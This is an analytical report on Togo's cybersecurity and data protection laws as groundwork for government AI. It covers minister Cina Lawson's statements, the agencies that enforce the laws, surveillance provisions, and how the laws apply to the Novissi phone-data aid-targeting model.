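# Cina Lawson on data protection and cybersecurity law as foundations for AI in Togo

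## What Lawson says about law, trust and AI

Cina Lawson is the minister responsible for digital policy in Togo, a West African country of about eight million people. She has held the post since 2010, according to The Benchmark's *Cina Lawson is steering Togo's digital transformation and innovation*. Since then, Togo has passed a cybersecurity law (2018) and a personal data protection law (2019), created an agency for each, and ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on both subjects. It has also begun to use artificial intelligence in government, most visibly to choose recipients of emergency cash aid in 2020. Lawson's own statements offer less evidence than this record does of a policy to legislate first so that people can trust the AI that comes later.

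Lawson's title has changed over time. A speaker biography in the Africa CEO Forum's *Les intervenants* lists her as Minister of Posts, Digital Economy and Technological Innovation. By September 2023 she was Minister of Digital Economy and Transformation, according to *Her Excellency Cina Lawson* (2023), a biography from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. According to ITU's *H.E. Cina Lawson*, she now heads the Ministry of Public Service Efficiency and Digital Transformation and sits on the ITU's AI for Good commission. Before 2010 she worked at the World Bank, helping governments carry out regulatory reforms, and then for the telecoms companies Alcatel-Lucent and Orange.

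Official profiles hint at how much importance she and her hosts give the two laws. The ITU commission's profile and the World Economic Forum's *Cina Lawson* both present her regulatory work as a way to encourage innovation, competition and private investment, and neither mentions data protection or cybersecurity law. An earlier profile, the CYBERSEC Forum's *Cina Lawson* from 2021, lists data protection and cybersecurity among her initiatives, along with universal digital ID and digital payments.

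### Two kinds of law

Cybersecurity law requires the people who run networks, servers and databases to guard them, makes breaking in a crime, and usually gives a public body the job of watching for attacks. Data protection law protects the people described by personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable natural person. Its duties fall on the data controller, the person or body that decides to collect and process the data and for what purpose, and they apply even if no one breaks into the database. According to Data Protection Africa's *Togolese Republic*, Togo's 2019 data protection law governs the collection, processing, transmission, storage and use of personal data, and binds the state and local authorities as well as companies.

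Voix du Togo ("Voices of Togo"), a government programme to teach AI the country's 50 national languages, shows why an AI system that uses citizens' data depends on both. allAfrica's *L'IA au service des langues locales* (2026) reported in July that the plan calls for at least 50 hours of validated speech and 6,000 pairs of translated sentences in each language, or about 2,500 hours of recordings in all. Later uses are more sensitive. A patient could describe symptoms in Ewe to a nurse who does not speak it, and software could translate a complaint or a witness statement into French, according to allAfrica's *De Lomé à Séoul, un mois d'octobre décisif pour le numérique togolais* (2026), a sponsored article.

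If a thief copies the patients' recordings, cybersecurity has failed. But if the servers are secure and another ministry quietly reuses the recordings to check who is claiming benefits, only data protection law gives the patients grounds to object. Data protection also depends on cybersecurity, since a right to have a recording erased does little for a patient once strangers have copies. Theft is a real concern in Togo. République Togolaise's *Il faut une culture de la prévention* describes ransomware, data theft and hacking as rising quickly while public services and businesses go digital.

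### Her statements, 2022 to 2026

Lawson gave her fullest public account of AI and citizens' data at a 2022 investment conference on Africa. In the transcript, Bloomberg's *Conversation with a Newsmaker*, she explained that Novissi, the 2020 emergency cash transfer programme, had used one algorithm on satellite images to find the poorest areas and another on mobile phone records to find the poorest people there. She treated the use of phone records as a point in Togo's favour, saying that some countries would be reluctant while Togo was "willing to be the testbed for new approaches".

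An audience member then asked how Togo would capture data from all its citizens. Lawson asked which data was meant, and the host guessed biometric data. She called that easy and said she had thought the question was how to create a data-based economy. She then described a platform that would connect government databases and open their data to the public by default. She said some of that data was not really confidential, and gave agriculture as an example. The remark implies that other data is confidential, but she did not say what protects it, and she never mentioned the data protection law, then in its third year. Asked about digital start-ups, she named infrastructure as the first step. A short conversation in front of investors is weak evidence of what a minister believes, but the question about citizens' data gave her an obvious opportunity to mention the law.

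She spoke at more length about law in the University of Oxford's *Cina Lawson*, an interview for a research project on Africa's digital partnerships. The interview is undated, but she refers in it to events of March 2022. She said Togo began its cybersecurity work in 2018 because studies showed the growing impact of cybercrime and the state had an "obligation to protect people and businesses". Togo then adopted laws and decrees, and later set up a national cybersecurity agency (ANCy) and Cyber Defense Africa, a joint venture with the Polish firm Asseco that runs the security services.

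Lawson mentioned trust in this interview when explaining why Togo had not simply bought equipment and training. Running a security service is a different skill, she said, and it requires "most importantly, building trust". Asseco's record with clients such as NATO would give the new venture credibility from its first day. So she meant the trust of citizens, officials and companies in a security provider, and she did not extend the point to AI. When the interviewer asked about strategies for negotiating digital projects and named data protection as one of the issues, Lawson talked about execution, knowledge transfer and hiring Togolese staff, but not about data protection.

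She spoke more directly about rules for data at a regional summit in Cotonou, Benin, on 17 and 18 November 2025. She said that Togo aimed to digitise all its ministries within eighteen months, by May 2027. This will produce large volumes of data, which need clear rules on access, use and sharing, according to *Togo Outlines AI Strategy Centered on Education and Regional Data Governance* (Dossavi, 2025). She added that West Africa has no unified standard for data sharing and called for "a clear framework to enable innovation and digital sovereignty". She wanted the region's states to align their rules on AI, which is also an aim of the summit's closing Cotonou Declaration.

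Lawson comes nearest to treating law as a foundation for AI when she asks for a framework to govern the flow of data between institutions and across borders, but this is still some way from that idea. Such a law may protect the individual or may mostly make sharing easier, and "digital sovereignty" refers to states' control over data, not citizens'. The "prerequisite" Dossavi writes about is high-speed internet in schools and health centres. This account gives a deadline for digitisation but not for the rules.

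Three weeks earlier, at a technology meeting in Lomé on 29 and 30 October 2025, Lawson praised a "clear, inclusive and ambitious" legal framework. She was referring to the Startup Act, not the laws of 2018 and 2019. The act, then a bill before parliament, offers young companies official labels, funding and protected spaces for testing new technology. The magazine CIO Mag reported her words in the issue that opens with Diallo's *L'intelligence artificielle, moteur de l'administration africaine de demain* (2025).

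In October 2026 Lawson attended the World Bank's summit on AI and digital technology in Seoul, where the organisers' programme included responsible AI that inspires trust. allAfrica's *Cina Lawson à Séoul pour le Sommet mondial sur l'IA* (2026) lists four subjects Togo planned to present, none of them a law: Novissi, a national AI training programme, Voix du Togo, and a project to connect schools, health facilities and local administrations. The sponsored article that followed in November summed up the Togolese "method" as connecting people, using data, training for future jobs and adapting AI to local conditions, and it too included no legal step.

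Lawson does not appear to have said in any published interview, article or speech, in French or English, that the two laws are preconditions for trustworthy AI. The parliamentary debates of 2018 and 2019 may contain something closer. Bédiani Béléi, chairman of the data protection authority (IPDCP), has tied data protection to trust more plainly than any other Togolese official. He spoke of "a digital space of trust" when the authority launched in March 2025, according to Togo First's *National Data Protection Authority Launches* (2025).

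### The precondition argument

Since Lawson has not made the argument herself, it has to be a reconstruction. Some of the material is hers, but the order and the logic are not:

1. AI in government needs data about citizens.
2. Citizens accept this only if they have protection against misuse and theft.
3. Protection needs law, and institutions able to apply it.

It follows that a government that wants trustworthy AI needs such laws and institutions.

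The premise about data is the safest of the three. Novissi could not have ranked individuals by poverty without their phone records. But some government AI uses little or no personal data, such as the project in Togo's Savanes region that combines AI with satellite data. The premise holds for systems that deal with people individually, which are the ones that raise the question of trust. Other African governments reason in a similar way. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) lists seven that are revising data protection law to cover AI, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa but not Togo. Angola has gone furthest, with draft provisions on credit scoring and on automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made solely by computer processing of their data.

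The argument is weaker on acceptance, and Lawson's own testimony does not fit it well. Asked in 2022 how Togo would bring biometric ID to rural areas, she said that people had learned from Novissi that an ID can bring them aid. Registering means losing a day's income, she said, so "you just need to make it worth it for individuals to have an ID". By her figures, about 1.6 million people signed up for Novissi, years before the IPDCP opened. On this account, people hand over data because they get something for it. One can reply that people who have lost their income in a pandemic will accept nearly anything, so their signing up is weak evidence of trust.

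The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise, because being trusted is different from being trustworthy. People may trust a system that leaks their data and distrust one that protects it well. The argument would be stronger without acceptance as a premise, if the claim were just that a system is not trustworthy unless the people in its database have some protection against the body that runs it. Acceptance would then explain why a government might provide that protection.

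On institutions, Lawson's account of 2018 and 2019 supports the premise. Togo had a cybersecurity law and an agency on paper, but she described an urgent need to make the agency operational, with too few specialists in the country to do it. The IPDCP now faces a similar problem. Its October 2026 roadmap is based on the view that a law is useless without infrastructure, and sets aside the next three years to train data protection officers, lawyers and engineers, according to allAfrica's *Vos données personnelles sont-elles protégées ?* (2026).

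The argument can be made in a strong or a weak form. In the strong form, no government AI system that uses personal data can be trustworthy until the laws are in force and the institutions are working. In the weak form, law makes trustworthy systems more likely and bad ones easier to correct, whether it comes before or after them. A single trustworthy system built without working institutions would disprove the strong form but not the weak one. Lawson's statements fit the weak form, and her enthusiasm for being a testbed is hard to reconcile with the strong one.

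Bitange Ndemo, Kenya's ambassador to the European Union, disputes this order. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025), he argued at an Internet Governance Forum session on 24 June 2025 that African states were adopting regulations before they understood what data could do for people. He wanted governments to show citizens practical benefits before introducing complex rules, and suggested reconsidering the African Union's data protection framework. He did set two preconditions, digital literacy and the capacity to manage data, and thought regulation would be less effective without them.

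Recent figures for Togo give his view some support. An index released around the Commonwealth summit in late 2026 gave the country 42.6 points out of 100 for AI readiness, below the threshold of 53, according to Togonews' *Jusqu'à 262 millions de dollars de gain potentiel pour le pays* (2026). It listed practical obstacles: fewer than half of young Togolese use the internet, mobile data costs about 9.5% of the average monthly income, and schools lack trained teachers.

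Other speakers at the forum gave reasons to resist this conclusion. Anriet Esterhuysen, the moderator, said that digital transformation works and benefits people only when they trust how institutions manage data. Wakabi Wairagala of CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, argued for independent bodies that can settle disputes and punish violations, and for particular attention to the data rights of minorities and marginalised groups. The point about data rights seems more important, because a data system may benefit some people and harm others. Showing the majority that a cash programme works does not help a person whom the algorithm wrongly passed over. The incoming head of the think tank Research ICT Africa complained of fragmented laws and weak enforcement. This is a case for stronger institutions, but also a reason to doubt that another complex statute would protect anyone.

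Ndemo, though, objects to complexity and timing. A few simple rules, such as a ban on reusing aid data for other purposes and a place to complain, could take effect the day a programme starts without delaying its benefits. His objection therefore seriously weakens the strong version of the argument but has little effect on the weak one.

### AI strategy and AI law in December 2026

Togo has a national AI strategy in some form, but its official status is unclear. In November 2025 Diallo's magazine reported that the government had just finalised it, with six pillars: skills, infrastructure, reliable and sovereign African datasets, adoption in priority sectors, support for research and start-ups, and ethical and inclusive governance in line with the African Union's strategy. In April 2026 Financial Afrik wrote that the country was still preparing a strategy, along with a Digital Code to update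 its regulations. In July allAfrica described the language project as part of the national strategy, as though the strategy were already in effect. These reports are compatible if the ministry finished a text in 2025 but the government had not yet formally adopted it. No decree or other act of adoption appears to be public.

Togo also appears to have no law specific to AI. The International Trade Administration's *Togo Country Commercial Guide*, a US government guide for exporters, says that the government plans to bring AI into all public services while regulatory conditions "are still being evaluated". Part of that evaluation took place abroad in October 2026, when a delegation from Togo AI Lab, which runs Voix du Togo, toured Germany, Luxembourg and Belgium to study AI and data governance and met the European Data Protection Supervisor, among others, according to TechReviewAfrica's *Togo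 AI Lab studies European best practices* (2026). For now, a Togolese ministry that deploys an AI system is subject to the country's general laws, chiefly those of 2018 and 2019.

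## The 2018 cybersecurity law and the national cybersecurity agency

Togo's parliament adopted its cybersecurity law on 6 December 2018, and the law is dated the following day. République togolaise's *Loi n° 2018-026 sur la cybersécurité et la lutte contre la cybercriminalité* (2018) is mostly criminal law, with 32 of its 48 articles covering offences and penalties and only five covering who must secure which systems. Those five matter more to a ministry planning an AI service because they apply before any breach occurs.

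### Who has to secure what

Under Articles 3 to 6, operators of essential services have the heaviest duties. These are public or private bodies whose services society or the economy depends on. The government sets the criteria for designation by decree, and ANCy, the national cybersecurity agency, names the operators. ANCy also checks their lists of essential networks and systems, sets security rules for them and audits them. It accredits operators that comply and can fine those that do not. *Protection des systèmes informatiques et de communication critiques en aviation civile* (Soule, 2026), a presentation from Togo's civil aviation authority, lists energy, telecoms, air transport and finance among the sectors covered.

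An organization qualifies as an operator of essential services only if a cyber incident could seriously interrupt its service. A mobile network easily meets that test. A small AI service that scores aid applications might not, because the country could manage without it for a week, even though a wrong score could deprive a family of its payment. ANCy may still inspect such a service, because Article 6 also makes the agency the authority for public bodies' information systems. But the article lets ANCy fine only operators of essential services, so the agency can inspect a ministry that is not on the list but cannot fine it under that article.

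ANCy has its own legal personality and budget but answers to two ministries. The security ministry is the government's authority on cybersecurity, and the digital ministry works with it on strategy. Article 7 also creates a Digital Sovereignty Fund to help pay for the strategies and for ANCy's work. As digital minister, Lawson alone authorises the fund's spending. It must be awkward for ANCy to report that either ministry has an insecure system.

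Some of this may have changed since June 2022, when parliament adopted two bills redefining ANCy's role, according to a Togo First report relayed by Cyber Tzar's *Togo* (2022). The basic scheme still seems to be in place, because Soule's June 2026 presentation cites the 2018 law and describes the same yearly audits.

The detailed rules took three and a half years. Article 3 says the council of ministers defines them by decree, while Article 6 says ANCy sets them. ANCy wrote them under a 2019 decree, and the prime minister signed them on 29 June 2022. République togolaise's *Règles de Cybersécurité* (2022) make an operator's board responsible for its security and require it to appoint a security officer. Cyber Defense Africa's *La Protection du Cyberespace Africain* counts 216 controls in the rules. A newly designated operator has three months to map its essential infrastructure, six months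 to name a contact, nine months to arrange monitoring by a security operations centre, and a year to produce a security plan.

Cyber Defense Africa (CDA), the state's joint venture with Asseco, audits each operator every year and sends ANCy a report. ANCy then decides whether to accredit or fine the operator, according to *Cybersecurity assurance in Togo*, which CDA's chief technology officer presented to an ITU workshop (Assih, 2023). The reports are secret, which is sensible because they list weaknesses, but ANCy could publish which operators have passed without helping attackers much.

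### An attack on a state AI service

Suppose a ministry uses a model to rank households for cash aid, and an intruder wants to move certain households up the list. Three offences are relevant, and two of them carry a heavier penalty when the state is the victim. Fines are in CFA francs (100 million is about €152,000).

| Offence | Ordinary penalty | Penalty when the state is the victim |
|---|---|---|
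| Entering or staying in a system without right (Article 8) | 6 months to 2 years in prison, a fine of 5 to 20 million, or both | 5 years and 15 to 60 million |
| Obstructing, distorting or interrupting a system (Article 9) | 3 to 5 years and 25 to 100 million | None specified in Article 9 |
| Adding, deleting, altering or taking data (Article 10) | 3 to 5 years and 25 to 100 million | 20 to 30 years and 50 to 150 million |

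The intruder commits the Article 8 offence by logging in with a stolen password, or by trying to. Changing the household records falls under Article 10. So does changing the model, because Article 2 defines data to include a program that makes a machine perform a function. Article 10 also covers adding data, which includes putting false records into the data the ministry uses to train the model. If the rankings come out wrong as a result, the intruder has also distorted the working of the system. Article 9 has no heavier penalty for doing this to the state, but Article 10 repeats the offence almost word for word and does carry the heavier penalty.

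The minimum sentence for the alteration therefore rises from three years to twenty. If the intruder had tampered with a private bank's credit model, the maximum would have been five years. Two other articles could raise the penalty further. Article 32 punishes attacks on essential infrastructure with the longest fixed-term sentence in Togolese law, and it covers insiders who exceed their authorised access. Article 35 sets a sentence of 30 years and a fine of five times the maximum for an organised gang that attacks the state.

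These penalties protect the state's system directly and households only indirectly. The law does not require the ministry to tell a family that someone altered its record, or to pay the aid it missed. The 2022 rules would probably help the family more than the threat of prison. They require operators to supervise administrator accounts, keep logs and separate development systems from live ones, which makes it harder to change a model secretly and easier to detect such a change. But the rules bind the ministry only if ANCy has designated it an operator.

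### Secure systems that make bad decisions

Even without an intruder, a model running exactly as its designers intended could rank a poor widow as comfortable because her son's calls make her phone look busy. No one would have broken the cybersecurity law. Article 2 defines cybersecurity as the capacity of networks and systems to resist actions that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. Integrity here means that no one has altered the data. It does not cover whether the data describe the widow correctly or whether phone use is a fair measure of poverty.

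None of the stated objectives of the 216 controls concerns the accuracy of a system's decisions either. They cover matters such as access, suppliers and backups. The law defines "algorithm" only as a step towards defining encryption, and no later article regulates algorithms. It also defines consent, sensitive data and the person whose data is processed, but it gives that person no rights. The widow has to look for those rights in the 2019 data protection law.

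Article 36 also exempts the state, local authorities and public establishments from the criminal liability that companies can face under the law. A prosecutor could still charge an individual official who misused a system.

### Why Lawson chose a joint venture

The government set up the law's institutions by decree in 2019, organising ANCy in February and creating CDA, a security company, in July. Until ANCy was working, Article 47 gave its duties to Lawson's ministry. When Novissi began choosing aid recipients by algorithm in 2020, Togo had both institutions, but the country's operators still had no detailed rules to follow.

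Lawson told the University of Oxford that ANCy needed two services quickly. These were a computer emergency response team, which warns of threats and handles incidents, and a security operations centre, which monitors clients' networks around the clock. She sought a partner because of the shortage of local specialists and Asseco's reputation.

She chose a joint venture so that Asseco would also have money at stake. The state holds about two thirds of CDA's capital of 1.965 billion CFA francs (about €3 million), and Asseco holds one third. She argued that, as a shareholder, Asseco would want CDA to be efficient and profitable and would have a reason to train its all-Togolese technical team. Asseco also has a say in choosing the chief executive. Its mandate lasts ten years, so if it began in 2019, the main test of the training will come when the mandate ends around 2029.

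Lawson did not discuss one weakness of the arrangement, which is that CDA audits operators for ANCy and also sells monitoring, consulting and penetration tests. An operator that must arrange monitoring within nine months may well buy it from the company that will later audit that operator. Under the 2022 rules, operators are to avoid conflicts of interest in their own security departments, and the same principle ought to apply to their auditor. The rules also provide for other firms approved by ANCy, which would help if operators used them.

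In May 2023, after the partnership began, Assih still listed a lack of trust from companies, citizens and partners among Togo's challenges, along with limited money and staff.

### Results so far

Togo's best-known result is its place in the second of five tiers in ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024). That tier is for countries scoring between 85 and 95 out of 100, and the world average is 65.7. Among sub-Saharan countries, only Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda and Tanzania are in the top tier. Cyber Defense Africa's *Strengthening CSIRT Capabilities* gives Togo's score as 88.8 and calls its improvement since 2018 the fastest in the world. The rise was steep, since Internet Society Pulse, a site that tracks the state of the internet, shows a score of 33, apparently from an earlier edition.

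However, the index measures commitments, so a country scores well by having laws, a response team, a strategy and training programmes, whether or not these stop many attacks. The ITU acknowledges this in the foreword, which describes making such efforts effective as the crucial next step. Togo's score is good evidence that the country has built the institutions the 2018 law called for, but weak evidence that a given ministry's database is safe.

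In March 2025 Lawson and the security minister launched construction of a headquarters for CDA. At the launch, the security minister cited Togo's score in the ranking and said the country aimed for the top tier, the Bantu Gazette reported. Lawson called the building a key step towards making Togo an African model of digital sovereignty and resilience.

Police, gendarmerie and ANCy share cybercrime investigations, with support from CDA. Observers have criticised this system for slow inquiries, poor cooperation and rising costs, Kakpo reported for Togo First. The national strategy for 2024–2028 would replace it with a single centre and a forensic laboratory. The strategy's four aims are awareness and training, protection of vital systems, a stronger response to incidents, and better legal tools against cybercrime, according to ITWeb Africa's *Togo unveils five-year cyber security master plan*.

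ANCy's director, Gbota Gwaliba, made a similar complaint in Togo First's *Lack of awareness is the main threat to cybersecurity in Togo*, saying that law enforcement was not yet organized well enough to catch cybercriminals. A twenty-year minimum sentence will not deter intruders who don't expect to be caught. Gwaliba also said that many companies and public bodies ignored security or claimed to have no budget for it.

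Newer evidence mostly covers plans and activity. LuxDev (2026), Luxembourg's development agency, describes a programme that supports the strategy and aims to make Togo a regional leader in cybersecurity. Soule's presentation reports that CDA audited the Lomé airport company's access controls, network security and data protection in October 2023, but gives no findings. Without numbers for failed audits, fines or successful attacks, outsiders cannot tell whether operators are more secure than they were in 2022.

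### Speech, interception and shutdowns

The civil liberties objection to the 2018 law is that it also gives the state new powers over the people it protects. Article 25 punishes anyone who uses a computer system to spread false information suggesting that an attack, damage or some other emergency has happened or is imminent. The penalty is one to three years in prison, a fine of 1 to 3 million CFA francs, or both. The article does not explicitly require the person to know the information is false. Someone who shares a mistaken report of deaths at a protest could face prison, unless a court decided that the offence requires intent. Article 28 is even vaguer, covering data "likely to disturb public order or security". According to Kakpo, the planned cybercrime centre will also combat fake news, so these articles may matter more in future.

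Articles 9 and 10 raise a separate problem, because they punish anyone who interferes with data or systems "with or without right". The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, makes such interference a crime only when it is intentional and without right. It sets the same conditions for access, and a Council of Europe comparison of the two texts shows that Togo's Article 8 follows them. Read literally, Articles 9 and 10 make it a crime for a clerk to correct a misspelt name. No sensible prosecutor would bring that case, but the wording leaves it to prosecutors to decide.

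This could affect the oversight of AI. A civil servant who copied records to show a journalist that an aid model was rejecting eligible families would risk prosecution for taking data to pass to someone else, free of charge, to the state's detriment. The minimum sentence is twenty years. Outside researchers who probe a government model for flaws also have little protection. Article 2 distinguishes intruders who seek gain or harm from those who take up an intellectual challenge that may improve security, but Article 8 punishes both alike.

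Article 44 lets a police investigator record the content of communications in real time, under the control of the public prosecutor, and require telecoms companies to help and keep quiet about it. The article requires no judge's warrant and sets no time limit. Article 46 extends this power to sworn agents of the national cybersecurity bodies, which seem to include ANCy, whose director also has a seat on the data protection authority. Article 45 goes further and allows "security interceptions" for purposes that the government sets by decree. Jones Day's *Government of the Republic of Togo develops cybersecurity framework* names Lawson's ministry as the client for which the law firm drafted a decree on legal interception.

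A judge's warrant would be an improvement, but perhaps a modest one. According to BTI, an index of political and economic transformation, Togo's courts lack independence and critical journalists face harassment. Spyware such as Pegasus can also bypass telecoms companies by reading messages on the phone itself. *Nothing Sacred* (2020), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Pegasus had targeted a Catholic bishop, a priest and two opposition figures in Togo in 2019. NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, says it sells only to governments.

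The clearest ruling against the government concerns internet shutdowns that predate the 2018 law. Togo cut internet access during protests in 2017, from 5 to 10 September and again from 19 to 21 September, according to ITREALMS's *Togo Internet shutdown* (2020). Seven Togolese organisations and a journalist sued, and the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled for them in *Amnesty International Togo and Others v. The Togolese Republic* (2020). The government had defended the shutdown on grounds of national security, but the court held that such a restriction needs a basis in law and that Togo had shown none.

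The court awarded each plaintiff 2 million CFA francs, or 16 million in all. It also ordered Togo not to shut down the internet again and to adopt a legal framework that protects freedom of expression in line with international human rights law, according to *Landmark Judgment*, an account by Media Defence, which represented the plaintiffs.

The 2018 law does not provide that framework. It contains no general power to shut down the internet, and under Article 38 only a court can cut off access to a website, after a conviction and for at most five years. But a law written to authorise shutdowns could meet the demand for a legal basis without protecting anyone. According to court documents cited in Access Now's *ECOWAS Togo court decision*, the government had ordered a draft of such a law, with no role for judges.

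Lawson gives the duty to protect people and businesses as the reason for the law. That duty is a good reason to punish an intruder who alters an aid list, but it does not justify letting the government decide by decree when it may eavesdrop on the people on the list.

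## The 2019 data protection law and its authority

A household that a government model wrongly ranks as comfortable has rights under the data protection law of 29 October 2019, but no remedy under the cybersecurity law. The Journal officiel de la République togolaise printed the data protection law in full as *Loi n° 2019-014 relative à la protection des données à caractère personnel* (2019), and the IPDCP, Togo's data protection authority, enforces it. Novissi, the emergency cash programme, is the best available test of how the law applies to AI, because researchers described its scoring system in detail and the government used that system only a year after the law appeared.

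### How Novissi chose the rural poor

Novissi began on 8 April 2020 without machine learning. It paid informal workers in Greater Lomé, whom the government identified from the occupations in its voter register, and reached about 510,000 people. For the rural phase late that year, the government wanted to find the poorest people but had no register of household income or wealth. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues worked with the charity GiveDirectly to help the government choose recipients, and they explain how in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

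Existing models had estimated wealth from satellite images for every 2.4 km by 2.4 km square in Togo. The researchers first averaged these estimates over each canton, the country's smallest administrative unit, and the government selected the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.

To rank people within those cantons, they used a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers from September 2020. A standard formula turned each person's answers about assets and household into an estimate of consumption. They then trained a model to identify which patterns of phone use went with low estimates, using hundreds of measures such as where people called from, how much they called at night and how they used mobile money. They used the model to score every subscriber on Togo's two networks. The records for March to September 2020 covered 5.83 million phone numbers, in a country of about eight million people.

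The programme could afford to pay the poorest 29%. In tests against the survey, the model missed 53% of this group, and 53% of the people it selected were outside it. Random selection would have missed about 70% of the group, and the other methods open to the government would have missed between 59% and 78%. These rates are approximate because the formula that defined "poor" explains only about half the variation in consumption.

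Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–2019, compared with 71% of men, and nobody could receive Novissi without access to a phone.

### Permission before processing

The 2019 law relies heavily on checks before processing begins. A data controller must follow one of three procedures.

| Procedure | When it applies | What the IPDCP does |
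|---|---|---|
| Declaration (Article 6) | Processing that no other procedure covers | Issues a receipt within a month, extendable once; processing may start only after that |
| Authorisation (Article 8) | Biometric or genetic data, health research, criminal records, national ID numbers, linked files, processing in the public interest | Grants or refuses permission |
| Opinion (Article 9) | State processing for security, criminal justice or the census, of sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, and for pay, pensions, taxes and "other settlements" | Gives a reasoned opinion before the government issues a regulation |

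Novissi seems to need authorisation on at least two grounds, since it served the public interest and joined voter records to phone records. The government could reply that working out who gets an aid payment is one of the "other settlements" in Article 9. It would then need only an opinion, which Article 9 does not oblige it to follow. But the phrase comes after salaries, pensions and taxes in the list, and officials calculate those from known amounts, which is different from predicting poverty from phone calls.

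Article 32 also requires authorisation when public bodies link files kept for different public purposes. The application must state which data they will link, why and for how long. Under Article 34, the link must not lead to discrimination or reduce anyone's rights. The platform for connecting government databases that Lawson described in 2022 would need this authorisation wherever it linked personal data from such files.

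An apparent drafting error puts all three procedures in doubt. Article 5 exempts from them any processing "mentioned in Article 2", but Article 2 lists everything the law covers, so on a literal reading nobody has to declare anything. The drafters probably meant Article 3, which lists uses the law does not cover, such as a private address book, and Parliament could fix the error by changing that one digit. *Brève analyse de la loi togolaise relative à la protection des données* (Awesso, 2020) leaves this item out of its list of exemptions. A court would probably ignore it too, since Articles 6 to 9 would otherwise be pointless. But skipping the procedures carries one to five years in prison, a fine, or both, and a defendant could fairly argue that no one should be convicted for following the text.

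Another exemption looks deliberate and may matter more. A controller that appoints an independent data protection officer is exempt from all three procedures, unless it plans to send data abroad. As written, the exemption covers even biometric data, though the separate rule on linking files still applies. The IPDCP plans to train such officers for ministries and companies, which could reduce the number of systems it sees in advance.

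Under Article 11, if the IPDCP misses its deadline for deciding on an authorisation, the applicant may go ahead. The law leaves the deadline to a later regulation. An authority with few staff could end up approving the most complicated systems by default, because those take longest to examine.

### Consent and the phone records

Article 14 normally requires consent for processing, but lets controllers proceed without it to meet a legal obligation, carry out a public-interest task, perform a contract, or protect the person's own interests or rights. Emergency aid is a public-interest task. The exception also applies when the body receiving the data has that task, which helps justify the phone companies' handing over their records.

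The processing must still be necessary, and Novissi is open to challenge on this point because the model scored millions of subscribers, while only about 245,000 tried to register for the rural phase. Read strictly, the requirement would have limited scoring to applicants. A looser reading would accept scoring everyone in advance as necessary because it let the programme pay people quickly in a pandemic. The strict reading seems more faithful to the law, since Article 16 also forbids collecting or using more data than the purpose requires, but a court might well have given an emergency programme some latitude.

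Aiken and colleagues obtained informed consent from the survey respondents before matching their answers to their phone records. They describe other protections for subscribers generally: the records contained no names, and the team replaced each phone number with a code and kept the data on secure university servers under a plan approved by an ethics committee at the University of California, Berkeley. They acknowledge that someone could still identify some people in such a dataset. Any agreement applicants gave when they registered, in November and December, would have come after the team had produced the scores, and most of the people scored never applied.

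If the servers were outside Togo, as seems likely, Article 28 is also relevant. It allows transfers only to countries with sufficient protection and requires the controller to inform the IPDCP first.

Article 37 requires that people be told when their data comes from someone else, such as a phone company, but it contains what appears to be another wrong cross-reference. It refers to the information listed in Article 36, which covers cookies and similar access to a user's device, instead of the general list in Article 35. A ministry could exploit the mistake to tell phone users almost nothing.

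Lawson does not appear to have spoken publicly about privacy in Novissi. Aiken and colleagues quote her only on the program's purpose of helping the people most vulnerable and most affected by the pandemic restrictions.

### Decisions based on a score

Article 27 is the closest Togolese law comes to a rule on AI. Its first paragraph stops courts from judging a person's behaviour solely on an automated assessment of their personality. Its second paragraph bars anyone from making a decision with legal effects for a person solely on the basis of automated processing that defines their profile or assesses aspects of their personality. The second paragraph would add very little if the article applied only to courts, though a ministry might argue for that reading because the article's heading refers only to court decisions.

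The article makes two exceptions. One is for decisions that grant what the person asked for. The other is for decisions about entering into or carrying out a contract, which do not count as solely automated if the person had a chance to comment. A bank could therefore use a model to reject a loan application after inviting the applicant's comments, and the article does not expressly require anyone to read them.

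Novissi's payments fall under that second exception, so only its refusals are in question. A poverty score built from someone's calls and movements is a profile in any ordinary sense. Officials chose the cantons and the number of people to pay, but those choices were the same for everyone. Among people who had registered correctly in an eligible canton, the score decided who qualified, which looks like a solely automated decision about a person.

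It is less clear whether a refusal had "legal effects". The government could argue that emergency aid was a gift nobody had a right to, so refusing it did not change the applicant's legal position. An applicant could answer that the state had set conditions for a public benefit and then ruled that she did not meet them. The applicant's reading better fits the purpose of Article 27, because a state could otherwise avoid the article by calling every benefit discretionary. The European Union's data protection regulation avoids much of this dispute because, unlike Togo's law, it also covers decisions that affect a person in a similarly significant way.

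The exception for granted requests also works badly when money is limited. Novissi ranked people against each other, so each wrongly approved applicant could take the place of someone poorer. Article 27 applies only to the refusal, as if the approval were harmless, although both come from the same ranking.

If the widow whose son's calls make her phone look busy wanted to challenge her score, Article 39 would entitle her to the information she needs to understand and contest the processing. Under Article 46 she could have inaccurate data corrected, and the controller would have to show within a month of her written request that it had done so. But the calls took place, and her complaint is about what the model inferred from them. The law gives her no explicit right to have an official reconsider the decision. It also sets no criminal penalty for breaking Article 27, though it sets one for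 failing to file a declaration, so she would have to rely on the IPDCP.

### Whether the law applied in 2020

The government may not have had to comply with any of this at the time. Article 95 gives public bodies two years from the law's entry into force to comply, and private bodies one year. If the law took effect on publication, the state had until late October 2021, well after the rural phase of Novissi.

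The text of Article 95 applies this delay to "all" processing, which would include Novissi. Its heading refers to "ongoing" processing, which suggests that only systems already running in October 2019 got extra time. On that reading, the law bound Novissi from its first day. The government has the better argument on the wording, because the neighbouring Article 94 expressly limits a different concession to state systems "already created", so the drafters evidently knew how to exclude new systems when they wanted to. But the purpose of a grace period favours the applicant, since the extra time makes most sense for systems that are already built, and a ministry designing a new one can follow the law from the start.

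Either way, the government could not have asked the IPDCP for permission, because the authority did not yet exist. The problem continued after both grace periods ended. The grace period for private bodies ended in late October 2020, and from then on any company that needed a receipt before processing data could not strictly comply, because there was nobody to issue one.

### The IPDCP's independence and powers

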